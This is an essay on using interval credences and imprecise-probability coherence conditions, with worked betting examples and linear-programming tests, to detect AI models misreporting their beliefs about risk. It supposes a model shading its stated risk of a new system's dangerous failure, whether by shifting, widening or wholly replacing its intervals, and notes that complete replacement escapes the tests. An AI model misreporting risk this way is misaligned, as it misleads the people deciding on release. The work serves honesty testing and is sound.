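# Coherence conditions for interval credences as honesty checks on AI systems

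## Interval credences, and honesty without an answer key

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An interval credence gives that degree as a range, such as 5% to 20%. The theory of imprecise probability, which statisticians and philosophers have developed since the 1960s, provides rules for how the ranges for a statement, its negation and its sub-cases must relate. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also state such ranges. If a model's ranges contradict one another, at least one of them may misstate what the model believes, and an evaluator could notice the contradiction without knowing any of the true answers. No published experiment appears to have used interval credences as an honesty test in this way, although researchers have run related tests on single probabilities.

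Suppose a company is about to release a new AI system and asks an existing model how likely the new one is to fail dangerously within a year. The model answers "between 2% and 5%". Nobody knows the right figure, because the new system has no past failures to count. The model may also have a reason to understate the risk. Its training may have rewarded reassuring replies, or it may be pursuing a goal that a delayed release would hinder.

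Researchers already ask models questions of this kind. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% gave answers from 0% to 70%. Kauk doubts that the models' agreement reflects independent judgment, and suspects that it comes from their training data and developers' choices in shaping their behaviour.

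Such answers may soon feed into formal risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyber attack, splits each into steps, and relies on a structured expert panel to estimate how much AI raises the attackers' chances of success. Because human experts for this work are scarce and expensive, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed experts simulated by language models as a possible supplement or replacement.

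### Accuracy, honesty and coherence

Accuracy is how well a report matches the world. A forecaster who gives each of many systems a 10% chance of failing is accurate, in one common sense, if about one in ten of them fails. Honesty is how well a report matches what the reporter believes. A weather reporter who says "no wind" because the wind gauge has jammed at zero, and who has no way of knowing it has jammed, is honest but wrong. Coherence is how well reports fit with one another. Giving 5% to failure and 80% to no failure is incoherent because the two probabilities must add up to 100%, as 5% and 95% do.

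An evaluator who wants to check the first two needs something to compare the report with, and has nothing for the questions that matter most here. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this problem precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it states the actual value of a variable, and honest if it states the value that is most probable according to the agent's beliefs. Developers can reward truthful answers about things they observe, but not about latent variables, which are hidden from them. The agent's beliefs may be latent too.

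Their main theorem shows that training that does not discriminate between equally capable agents may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. This can happen even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training, as long as it would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The result is about training on feedback and leaves open what a separate test might catch, but the tester also lacks an answer key for both the world and the agent's beliefs.

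Coherence can be checked without an answer key. If a model reports 5% for failure and 80% for no failure, anyone can tell that the two are inconsistent without knowing the true risk or what the model believes. But a coherent report can still be dishonest, for example if a model believes the risk is 20% and reports 5% for failure and 95% for no failure.

### Credences as betting prices

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave coherence an exact meaning by treating a credence as a price. A reporter with a credence of 0.20 that the system will fail regards 20 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it fails and nothing otherwise. The reporter would buy the ticket for anything less or sell it for anything more.

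De Finetti's theorem links such prices to the ordinary rules of probability: no event has a probability below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. If a set of prices breaks these rules, a bettor can combine bets at those prices so that the reporter loses whatever happens. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the rules leave no room for a guaranteed loss, at least with a finite number of bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the converse matters as much as the theorem, since without it obeying the rules would bring no advantage.

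Two bets are enough to show the loss. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.20 that a system will fail and 0.80 that it will not. When someone asks about danger, it lowers the first to 0.05 but leaves the second at 0.80. A bettor buys one ticket on each outcome from the model for 5 + 80 = 85 cents, and each ticket pays a dollar if its outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model loses 15 cents whether or not the system fails.

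The theorem does not predict who will lose money, because a reporter can refuse to bet, and a bettor who took the opposite side of each bet would give an incoherent reporter a guaranteed gain. De Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, with whom the argument began, both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, read de Finetti's later papers as showing that he did not mean the betting scheme literally, but used it to define subjective probability under idealised conditions. That reading suits a language model, which has no money to lose, since the prices are a common scale for comparing its answers.

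### Buying prices and selling prices

De Finetti's scheme requires the reporter to give one fair price for every ticket, however little they know. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, repeat the standard objection that a reporter with little information may have no real preference between buying and selling at some prices, so a forced choice at those prices would be arbitrary.

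The remedy is to ask for two prices. The lower probability, l, is the highest price at which the reporter would buy the ticket, and the upper probability, u, is the lowest price at which the reporter would sell it. With l = 0.05 and u = 0.20, the reporter buys at 5 cents or less, sells at 20 cents or more, and does neither in between. The width of the interval is u − l, here 0.15. De Finetti's single price is the special case where l = u. The ranges in Kauk's survey are different, because Kauk asked each model for bounds that it was 90% confident contained the probability, and those bounds don't commit the model to buying or selling at any price.

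Reported intervals also define a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that fits them. Each distribution assigns an exact probability to every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and collectively represent the reporter's view.

*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. For a randomly drawn ball, the credence in black should be exactly 0.3. On the view Lyon describes, the credence in blue should be the whole interval from 0 to 0.7, and so should the credence in red. But every probability function that fits the urn assigns exactly 0.7 to "red or blue", so none can assign 0.7 to both colours. Intervals for related events therefore constrain each other, and these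 constraints can be checked using conditions on the reported endpoints.

Two prices can also express a difference that one number can't. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has good grounds for a credence of 0.5 in heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. With intervals, the first person reports exactly 0.5 and would buy a ticket on heads at 49 cents or sell one at 51. The second can report the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, which means they would buy the ticket only if it were free and sell it only for the full dollar. A model's answer of "50%" to a question about an untested AI system could reflect either position.

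Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows in how each person's credence responds to new evidence. One more head hardly moves the credence of the person who has seen a hundred tosses, but it moves the other person's a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the point but objects that it does not justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin.

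### Where the theory comes from

The theory grew out of work on de Finetti's scheme. C.A.B. Smith replaced the single price with separate buying and selling prices in 1961, and Peter Williams developed the idea into a full theory in a 1975 report, published in 2007. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued from the 1970s that refusing to name a number can be the reasonable response to thin evidence. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought the results together and did much to popularize the name "imprecise probability", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*.

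De Finetti was not persuaded. Writing with the statistician Leonard Savage in 1962, he compared an interval to what we know about a triangle's area when we know only its longest and shortest sides. We can only bound the area, but the triangle still has an exact one. On this view, every interval stands in for an exact credence and only reflects how imprecisely someone has measured it. Levi held that the credence itself can be indeterminate, even for someone who introspects accurately.

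The dispute affects which intervals count as honest. If an exact credence lies behind the interval, any interval that contains it is true, even if imprecise, so many different intervals would be honest. If the credence is itself a range, an honest report gives the endpoints of that range, and changing either one misstates the credence.

### Three forms of shading

Shading means reporting a credence that differs from the one held, in order to influence the listener. A speaker can shade a single number only up or down, but can also widen or narrow an interval.

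A model that holds an interval of 0.20 to 0.30 for the probability of dangerous failure can mislead a listener in two ways. It can shift the interval and report 0.02 to 0.12, which makes the risk look small but sounds just as well informed because the width is the same. Or it can widen the interval and report 0.01 to 0.80. The reported interval still contains the held one, so the model has said nothing it regards as false, but the listener doesn't learn that the model considers the risk to be at least 20%, which might have been enough to delay the release.

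The most thorough method is to replace the whole set of beliefs with another consistent set. The model reports 0.02 to 0.12 for failure and 0.88 to 0.98 for no failure, and lowers its figures for each separate way of failing accordingly. A sincere but more optimistic reporter could have given all of these answers. The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe would produce reports of this form if its evaluator's beliefs were coherent, although it need not be trying to influence anyone.

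A shift confined to one question can conflict with answers the model did not change. Widening only adds distributions to the credal set, so it cannot by itself turn sound prices into a guaranteed loss. A complete replacement produces no conflict.

### Does a language model have credences to misreport?

Saying that a model is shading assumes that it has a credence. Philosophers disagree about whether models have credences, as part of a wider argument over whether language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the opposing camps inflationists and deflationists.

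In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's statement that it is 75% confident is weak evidence, because training on human text teaches it to produce such sentences whether or not it has credences. Researchers can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model has anything like a graded belief.

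Their second worry would remain even if models did have credences. A model generates its answer partly at random, so it might have stated a different figure, and the user's settings change how widely the figures vary. In Kauk's survey, stable differences between models and their settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in single answers, against 85% for averages of five. Two stated probabilities could therefore conflict because of randomness alone. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes earlier research showing that models break basic rules of probability when they report credences, and a sceptic can take this as a sign that the numbers don't reflect a settled belief.

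Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the best reply so far. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise, and point out that people's stated probabilities break the rules too. Their test is whether one hidden number per case can predict how a model will respond to very different requests. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest.

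For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This largely answers the worry that stated confidence measures nothing. Weaker models did much worse, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. That is awkward for a theory that defines credences by betting prices, although the effect had mostly disappeared in the strongest model.

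Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. They also studied only one-off decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. None of the tasks gave the model an obvious reason to mislead, so the 90% figure may not hold for a model that is distorting its reports. Coherence alone cannot make up for this. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as marks of a belief inside a model, but they expect many internal structures to be roughly coherent without being beliefs.

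It is also unclear whether the credence belongs to the trained model or to the model in the middle of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers was due to differences in the preceding reasoning. Two probabilities from separate conversations can therefore contradict each other even if the model reported both honestly.

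## The coherence conditions and how strong each one is

An evaluator who collects several intervals from a model needs exact rules for deciding whether they conflict. The theory of imprecise probability supplies five conditions: avoiding sure loss, conjugacy, superadditivity, subadditivity and coherence. They differ in strength in ways that are easy to get wrong. For example, two answers can violate conjugacy without exposing the reporter to a guaranteed loss, while a long list of answers can satisfy conjugacy, superadditivity and subadditivity and still expose the reporter to a guaranteed loss.

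Most of the examples below concern a new AI system over one year. Exactly one of three outcomes will occur: the system does not fail dangerously, its first dangerous failure comes from misuse by a person, or its first dangerous failure comes from a malfunction. "Failure" means either of the last two outcomes, so in any single distribution, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of misuse and malfunction.

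### Avoiding sure loss

A set of intervals avoids sure loss if no combination of bets that the reporter accepts loses money in every outcome. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008), in *Exchangeable Lower Previsions*, state the condition for bets of any kind. For tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, it takes the following form. Choose any events A₁, …, Aₙ from the list and any stakes s₁, …, sₙ that are zero or more. Then in at least one outcome

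s₁(A₁ − l(A₁)) + … + sₙ(Aₙ − l(Aₙ)) ≥ 0,

where Aᵢ counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each bracket is the reporter's gain on one ticket bought at the lower probability. The formula needs no separate term for tickets sold at the upper probability, because selling a ticket on an event amounts to buying one on its negation.

The condition holds exactly when the credal set contains at least one distribution. If some distribution fits all the intervals, then under that distribution every ticket is worth at least what the reporter pays for it, so the reporter's expected gain cannot be negative. A bet that loses in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so the reporter cannot be led into one. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

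Suppose a model reports 0.05 to 0.20 for failure and 0.80 to 0.95 for no failure. These intervals avoid sure loss because a 10% chance of failure fits both. If the model instead reports 0.30 to 0.40 for failure and keeps the other interval, its lower bounds commit it to paying 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if failure occurs and 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.10 together and pay 1 in total, so the model loses 0.10 whatever happens.

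*From imprecise probability assessments to conditional probabilities with quasi additive classes* (2012) calls intervals "g-coherent" if one probability can be chosen from each so that the chosen probabilities are coherent together. When none of the questions is conditional on another event, g-coherence is the same as avoiding sure loss.

Pelessoni and Vicig point out in *Convex Imprecise Previsions* that the condition even allows an event to have a smaller lower probability than another event it contains. A model could give misuse a lower probability of 0.05 and failure a lower probability of 0.03, although every case of misuse is a case of failure. No bettor can exploit this, because a distribution with 0.06 on misuse and 0.04 on malfunction respects both bounds. The 0.03 is lower than it should be, since the bound on misuse already implies that failure has a probability of at least 0.05.

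### Conjugacy

Conjugacy links an event to its negation:

u(A) = 1 − l(not A).

*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) makes conjugacy true by definition, because buying a ticket on A for a price p is the same bet as selling a ticket on not-A for 1 − p. The buyer gains 1 − p if A happens and loses p if it doesn't. The seller keeps the 1 − p if A happens, and otherwise pays out 1 and so loses p. The highest price for buying A must therefore equal 1 minus the lowest price for selling not-A. Nobody can violate conjugacy in Walley's theory, because the reporter gives only one of the two numbers and the definition supplies the other.

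Dual questions are a pair of questions, one about an event and one about its negation. A language model can violate conjugacy because an evaluator can ask them separately, even in separate conversations, and nothing forces the four endpoints of its answers to satisfy the condition. If a model reports 0.6 to 0.8 for A, conjugacy requires 0.2 to 0.4 for not-A, so an answer of 0.1 to 0.3 violates it.

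That failure does not expose the model to a sure loss. The answer for not-A implies that A is between 0.7 and 0.9, while the direct answer puts A between 0.6 and 0.8. These ranges overlap from 0.7 to 0.8, so a bettor cannot combine bets at the model's prices to make the model lose whether or not A is true. The model has still misstated its prices, because it gave 0.6 as the most it would pay for a bet on A, but its answer about not-A commits it to paying 0.7.

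Suppose the model reports 0.6 to 0.7 for A and 0.1 to 0.2 for not-A. The second interval implies that A is between 0.8 and 0.9, which doesn't overlap the first. A bettor can buy a ticket on A from the model for 0.7 and a ticket on not-A for 0.2, or 0.9 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay 1, so the model is certain to lose 0.1.

In general, as long as neither interval is upside down, dual answers avoid sure loss when

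l(A) + l(not A) ≤ 1 ≤ u(A) + u(not A).

Conjugacy demands much more: the lower probability of an event and the upper probability of its negation must add up to exactly 1. With more than two outcomes, a model that meets this condition can still lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives misuse, malfunction and no failure 0.4 to 0.5 each, and gives each of their negations 0.5 to 0.6. These intervals satisfy conjugacy, but the three lower probabilities add up to 1.2. If the model buys a ticket on each outcome at its lower probability, it spends 1.2 and gets back 1, because only one ticket pays out.

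### Superadditivity and subadditivity

These two conditions concern events A and B that exclude each other:

l(A or B) ≥ l(A) + l(B) (superadditivity)

u(A or B) ≤ u(A) + u(B) (subadditivity)

Suppose a model gives misuse a probability of 0.05 to 0.10 and malfunction 0.10 to 0.15. A lower probability of 0.20 for failure satisfies superadditivity because it is at least 0.15, the sum of the two lower probabilities. A lower probability of 0.12 fails because the model would pay 0.05 for a ticket on misuse and 0.10 for a ticket on malfunction, which together make a ticket on failure, but would pay only 0.12 for that ticket directly. An upper probability of 0.22 for failure satisfies subadditivity, while 0.30 fails because anyone can buy the misuse and malfunction tickets from the model for a total of 0.25.

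Single probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up exactly, but lower probabilities need not. In the urn from the previous section, red and blue each have a lower probability of 0, but "red or blue" has a lower probability of 0.7. The distribution that makes red as unlikely as possible makes blue as likely as possible, so the two minimums never occur together. An evaluator who expected lower probabilities to add up would wrongly conclude that an honest reporter had contradicted itself.

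A model can break either condition and still avoid sure loss. If it gives failure an interval of 0.12 to 0.25, a distribution with 0.07 on misuse and 0.12 on malfunction fits all three answers. The loss becomes certain only when the interval for the whole lies entirely outside the range the parts allow, for instance if the model would sell a ticket on failure for 0.12. A bettor could then buy that ticket and sell the model tickets on the two parts for a total of 0.15, and the model would lose 0.03 in every outcome.

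### Coherence

Coherence requires each reported endpoint to be the true minimum or maximum over the credal set. For every event on the list,

l(A) = the smallest P(A) among distributions in the credal set,

u(A) = the largest P(A) among distributions in the credal set.

A reporter can fail this by stating an endpoint that no fitting distribution reaches, as in all the failures of conjugacy, superadditivity and subadditivity above. Pelessoni and Vicig explain that avoiding sure loss considers only bets in favour of the events, while coherence also allows at most one bet against. The extra bet shows whether the reporter's other prices commit it to paying more for a ticket than it said it would.

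The answers 0.05 to 0.10 for misuse, 0.10 to 0.15 for malfunction and 0.15 to 0.25 for failure are coherent. The lowest values for misuse and malfunction add up to 0.15 and the highest to 0.25, so each endpoint can be attained by probabilities that fit all three intervals. If the answer for failure changes to 0.22 to 0.25, superadditivity still holds, since 0.22 is more than 0.15, and so does subadditivity. But if failure has a probability of at least 0.22 and misuse at most 0.10, malfunction must have at least 0.12, which is above the model's lower bound of 0.10. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on failure for 0.22 and buy a ticket on misuse from it for 0.10, which in effect leaves the model with a ticket on malfunction that cost it 0.12.

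Walley gives a longer chain of inequalities that catches this case. For events that exclude each other,

l(A) + l(B) ≤ l(A or B) ≤ l(A) + u(B) ≤ u(A or B) ≤ u(A) + u(B).

The incoherent answers break the second link, because 0.22 exceeds 0.10 + 0.10. The middle links add nothing if the evaluator also has intervals for the negations and conjugacy holds, since they then follow from superadditivity and subadditivity. In the example, conjugacy gives "no failure" an upper probability of 0.78 and "no malfunction" an upper probability of 0.90. "No malfunction" covers two cases, misuse and no failure. Their upper probabilities add up to only 0.88, so subadditivity fails. Asking about negations therefore makes the simple conditions stronger.

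Coherence implies all the other conditions. For example, it implies superadditivity for disjoint A and B. Of the distributions that fit the intervals, the one that makes "A or B" least likely still gives A at least l(A) and B at least l(B), so l(A or B) is at least l(A) + l(B). Among the weaker conditions, avoiding sure loss does not imply conjugacy, superadditivity or subadditivity. The seven-outcome example below proves that those three together do not imply avoiding sure loss.

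For single probabilities, most of the distinctions between these conditions disappear. *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) cites the theorem that a set of single fair prices is coherent if and only if it avoids sure loss. With intervals, answers can contradict one another without guaranteeing a loss, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count such answers as failures.

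### Tests for a complete list of cases

The conditions become simple arithmetic when an evaluator asks about a partition, which is a list of cases of which exactly one must occur. Let the cases have intervals from l₁ to u₁, from l₂ to u₂, and so on, with no interval upside down. The answers avoid sure loss when

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ 1 ≤ u₁ + … + uₙ.

They are coherent when, in addition, every case i satisfies

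uᵢ + (the sum of all other lower probabilities) ≤ 1,

lᵢ + (the sum of all other upper probabilities) ≥ 1.

Ristic, Benavoli and Arulampalam (2022), in *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, credit both tests to a 1994 paper by de Campos, Huete and Moral, and call the stricter one "reachability". A distribution can give case i its full upper probability only if that probability plus the lower probabilities of the other cases is at most 1, because each of the others needs at least its lower probability. Conversely, if this sum is at most 1, one can fix case i at its upper probability, start the others at their lower probabilities, and raise them until the total reaches 1. This is possible because the upper probabilities add up to at least 1. The argument for lower probabilities is the same in reverse.

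With misuse at 0.05 to 0.10 and malfunction at 0.10 to 0.15, everything depends on what the model reports for no failure:

| Interval for no failure | Sum of lower probabilities | Sum of upper probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.10 | Coherent |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.20 | Avoids sure loss, but no distribution reaches 0.70 or 0.95 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.20 | Sure loss of 0.05 |

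In the middle row, the upper probability of 0.95 and the other two lower probabilities add up to 1.10, so 0.95 is too high by 0.10. The lower probability of 0.70 and the other two upper probabilities add up to 0.95, so 0.70 is too low by 0.05. Correcting both ends gives 0.75 to 0.85, the interval in the top row.

The same arithmetic gives bounds for any combination of cases, using a formula in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025). The lower probability of a combination is the sum of the lower probabilities inside it or 1 minus the sum of the upper probabilities outside it, whichever is larger. The upper probability is the sum of the upper probabilities inside it or 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities outside it, whichever is smaller. For failure, with the top row's answers, both calculations of the lower bound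 give 0.15 and both calculations of the upper bound give 0.25. An evaluator can ask the model about failure directly and compare its answer with these bounds.

Cases often divide further, as misuse might divide into misuse by criminals and misuse by governments. Moral, Cano and Gómez-Olmedo (2021), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Intervals*, extend the efficient methods to such trees. In their example, each of four outcomes has an interval of 0.1 to 0.4, and the outcomes form two pairs with intervals of 0.25 to 0.6. These intervals avoid sure loss, since giving every outcome a probability of 0.25 satisfies them all. They are not coherent, though, because the two pairs' probabilities must sum to 1. If neither pair can exceed 0.6, neither can fall below 0.4, so no distribution that satisfies all the intervals reaches the pairs' lower bound of 0.25.

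### Why checking pairs of events is not enough

An evaluator who checks only conjugacy for every event, and superadditivity and subadditivity for every pair of mutually exclusive events, can miss a sure loss. A small geometry called the Fano plane provides an example.

The Fano plane has seven points and seven lines. Each line contains three points, each point lies on three lines, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. With the points numbered 1 to 7, the lines are 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Here the points stand for seven outcomes, one of which must occur. An event is any set of points, and a bet on a line wins if the outcome is one of its three points.

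A reporter gives the certain event a lower probability of 1, every other event that contains a whole line of the Fano plane 0.45, and all remaining events 0. Conjugacy fixes the upper probabilities. If you divide the plane's points into two groups, exactly one group contains a whole line. So of the 126 events that are neither certain nor impossible, 63 contain a line and get the interval 0.45 to 1, and the other 63 get 0 to 0.55.

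Superadditivity holds. Any two lines share a point, so two mutually exclusive events cannot both contain a line, and their lower probabilities add up to at most 0.45. If one of them contains a line, their union also contains it and has a lower probability of at least 0.45.

Subadditivity also holds. If either event contains a line, its upper probability is already 1. If neither does, their upper probabilities add up to 1.10, which is more than any event can have. (An impossible event has 0 for both endpoints and changes nothing.)

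Yet the reporter is willing to buy a ticket on each of the seven lines for 0.45, which comes to 7 × 0.45 = 3.15. Each point lies on exactly three lines, so three tickets pay 1 each whatever the outcome, and the reporter is certain to lose 0.15. No probability distribution gives every line a probability of at least 0.45, because the seven probabilities always add up to 3 and so average 3/7, or about 0.43.

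Any value above 3/7 and up to 0.5 would show the same problem as 0.45, because the pairwise conditions hold up to 0.5 and a sure loss exists above 3/7. Partition tests don't detect the problem either, because however you divide the seven outcomes into separate cases, the intervals for those cases pass both the test for avoiding sure loss and the stricter test for coherence. The evaluator finds the contradiction only by considering all seven overlapping events at once.

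A theorem from cooperative game theory explains what went wrong. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently studied when a group can divide its winnings so that no coalition would do better alone. *On balanced capacities* (Radul, 2021) proves a version with events instead of coalitions and probability distributions instead of divisions. The theorem uses balanced collections, which *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2022) defines using weights. A collection of events is balanced if we can give each event a weight so that, for every outcome, the weights of the events containing it add up to 1. A fitting distribution exists if and only if, for every balanced collection, the weighted sum of the lower probabilities is at most 1.

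A partition is a balanced collection in which every weight is 1. The seven Fano lines are also balanced, with a weight of 1/3 each, and their weighted sum is 7 × 0.45 / 3 = 1.05. To rule out every sure loss with inequalities of this kind, an evaluator would need a complete list of the smallest balanced collections. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) notes that their number is finite but describes listing them as an open problem.

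There is a stronger pairwise condition that does catch the Fano example. It covers overlapping events, and mathematicians call it 2-monotonicity:

l(A or B) + l(A and B) ≥ l(A) + l(B).

2-monotonicity requires the lower probabilities of any two events to sum to no more than the lower probabilities of their union and intersection combined. For two Fano lines, the first sum is 0.90. Their union has 0.45 and their shared point has 0, so the condition fails. According to Walley, 2-monotonicity is sufficient for coherence when it holds for all events, but coherent reporters can violate it.

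Suppose someone knows that two coins are each fair but suspects a link between them, which could make them always match or always differ. The lower probability of heads is 0.5 for each coin. "At least one head" has a lower probability of 0.5, reached when the coins always match, and "two heads" has a lower probability of 0, reached when they always differ. These last two lower probabilities add up to 0.5, but 2-monotonicity requires them to add up to at least 1, the sum of the lower probabilities of heads for the two coins. A test based on 2-monotonicity would therefore classify these sensible beliefs as contradictory.

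### The full test

A complete test has to check all the answers together, which linear programming can do. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum when the unknowns must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the finest outcomes, each of which settles every question on the list.

To test for sure loss, the evaluator looks for probabilities that are never negative, add up to 1 and satisfy l(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ u(A) for every reported event. If the program finds a solution, the answers avoid sure loss. If there is none, it is useful to know how far the answers are from having one. So the evaluator adds one more unknown, the slack s, which must be at least 0, and asks for its smallest value such that

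l(A) − s ≤ P(A) ≤ u(A) + s

for every event. A slack of 0 means that the answers avoid sure loss. A positive slack is the amount by which every interval would have to grow at each end before one distribution could fit them all. Pelessoni and Vicig study the same quantity as the smallest constant that one must subtract from all the buying prices to remove a sure loss.

By duality, the least slack also equals the largest loss a bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to one ticket, so it is the interval counterpart of the arbitrage profit for single probabilities. The answers of 0.6 to 0.7 for a claim and 0.1 to 0.2 for its negation lost 0.1 on two tickets, so their slack is 0.05. The probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 are each 0.05 outside the corresponding interval. The Fano prices lost 0.15 on seven tickets, so their slack is about 0.021.

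If the answers avoid sure loss, the evaluator can then test coherence. For each event, one program finds the smallest P(A) the intervals allow and another finds the largest. These values form the natural extension, which is the tightest set of intervals implied by the reported ones. De Cooman and colleagues state that the answers are coherent exactly when they match their natural extension. For the incoherent answers above, with failure at 0.22–0.25, the natural extension narrows misuse from 0.05–0.10 to 0.07–0.10 and malfunction from 0.10–0.15 to 0.12–0.15. The differences show which endpoints are looser than the model's other answers imply, and by how much, but not which answers the model should change.

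Natural extension also gives bounds for questions not yet asked. The same three answers imply a probability of 0.75 to 0.78 for no failure. If the model then reports an interval that extends beyond this range, its answers are incoherent. If the interval lies entirely outside the range, its answers also guarantee a loss.

An expert can give a narrower interval than the natural extension without contradicting earlier answers. In Walley's example, an expert gives two events a probability of exactly 0.5 each and says nothing about how they are related. The natural extension for both happening is 0 to 0.5, so an expert who then reports 0.2 to 0.3 has added new information. There is a limit, because a new answer can also raise the bounds the expert has already given for other events. Nakharutai and colleagues show how to calculate where that begins.

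The method works with comparisons as well as numbers. In another of Walley's examples, someone judges that a football team will probably not win, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. Each judgement becomes a linear inequality, and the natural extension gives a probability of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss.

The intervals carry less information than the judgements that produced them. They allow a distribution with 1/3 on a win and 1/2 on a draw, although the person said a win was more probable. If a model gave these three intervals and then called a draw more likely than a win, an evaluator would find no conflict using the intervals alone. The evaluator would have to ask for the comparisons too and add them to the program.

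### How the cost grows

Testing for sure loss takes one linear program, and testing coherence takes two more for each event. The size of the programs depends mainly on the number of finest outcomes. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) notes that n events can generate up to 2ⁿ of them. Ten yes-or-no questions with no logical connection produce 1,024 outcomes, 20 produce about a million, and 30 about a billion.

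Logical connections between questions reduce the number of possible outcomes. Questions about A, about B and about "A or B" have four possible outcomes instead of eight, and a list of cases of which exactly one must occur has only as many outcomes as cases. An evaluator who designs the questions can therefore limit the computation the test needs by choosing connected ones. Unconnected questions would be a poor choice anyway, because their answers barely constrain one another.

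Computing time is not an obstacle for small and medium-sized sets of questions. Nakharutai and colleagues timed three standard algorithms on random problems with up to 256 outcomes and 256 bets. They found no tangible difference on small problems, but on large ones their improved version of the primal-dual method ran at least three times faster than the others.

A separate computational problem arises if someone wants intervals for every possible event, because N outcomes form 2ᴺ events. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) converts the outputs of image classifiers into credal sets, and one of its datasets has 100 classes, so it calculates lower probabilities only for a fixed number of the most relevant groups of classes. An honesty test can also restrict the events it covers, because it needs constraints only for those the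 evaluator asked about.

Independence assumptions require more computation. To require that misuse of one system be independent of misuse of another, in the ordinary sense, the evaluator must set the probability of both equal to the product of two unknowns, which makes the program nonlinear. Ristic and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined intervals from several sources to predict how late a ship would arrive. With seven variables, their calculation took 16.12 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the same network with single probabilities.

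When exact calculation is too slow, Walley suggests simpler formulas that give valid but looser bounds. An evaluator who used them would miss some contradictions but never report a false one. Other shortcuts can produce false contradictions. Sangalli and colleagues consider four cases, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, in which a further event has lower probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The exact lower probability of that event is 0.52, but one shortcut, which replaces the intervals with a more convenient mathematical object, gives 0.54. An evaluator who relied on it would wrongly judge a model that reported 0.52 to be incoherent.

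## Asking a language model for lower and upper probabilities

Before applying the coherence conditions, an evaluator has to prompt the language model for intervals. The prompt's wording affects both what the numbers mean and which contradictions can appear. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) developed what they describe as the first method for having a model state imprecise probabilities. They wanted a better measure of a model's uncertainty and did not study honesty. One step would have to change before their procedure could serve as an honesty check.

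### The interval prompt and its variants

Researchers usually ask a model for one number, such as "80% confident". Yang and colleagues argue that one number mixes two kinds of uncertainty. First-order uncertainty comes from the question, for instance when several answers are acceptable. Second-order uncertainty is about the probabilities themselves, and more information could reduce it. In their example, a question asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, and the options include England and Wales, which hosted it jointly. A model might rate the two as equally likely because both are acceptable, or because it knows nothing about the tournament.

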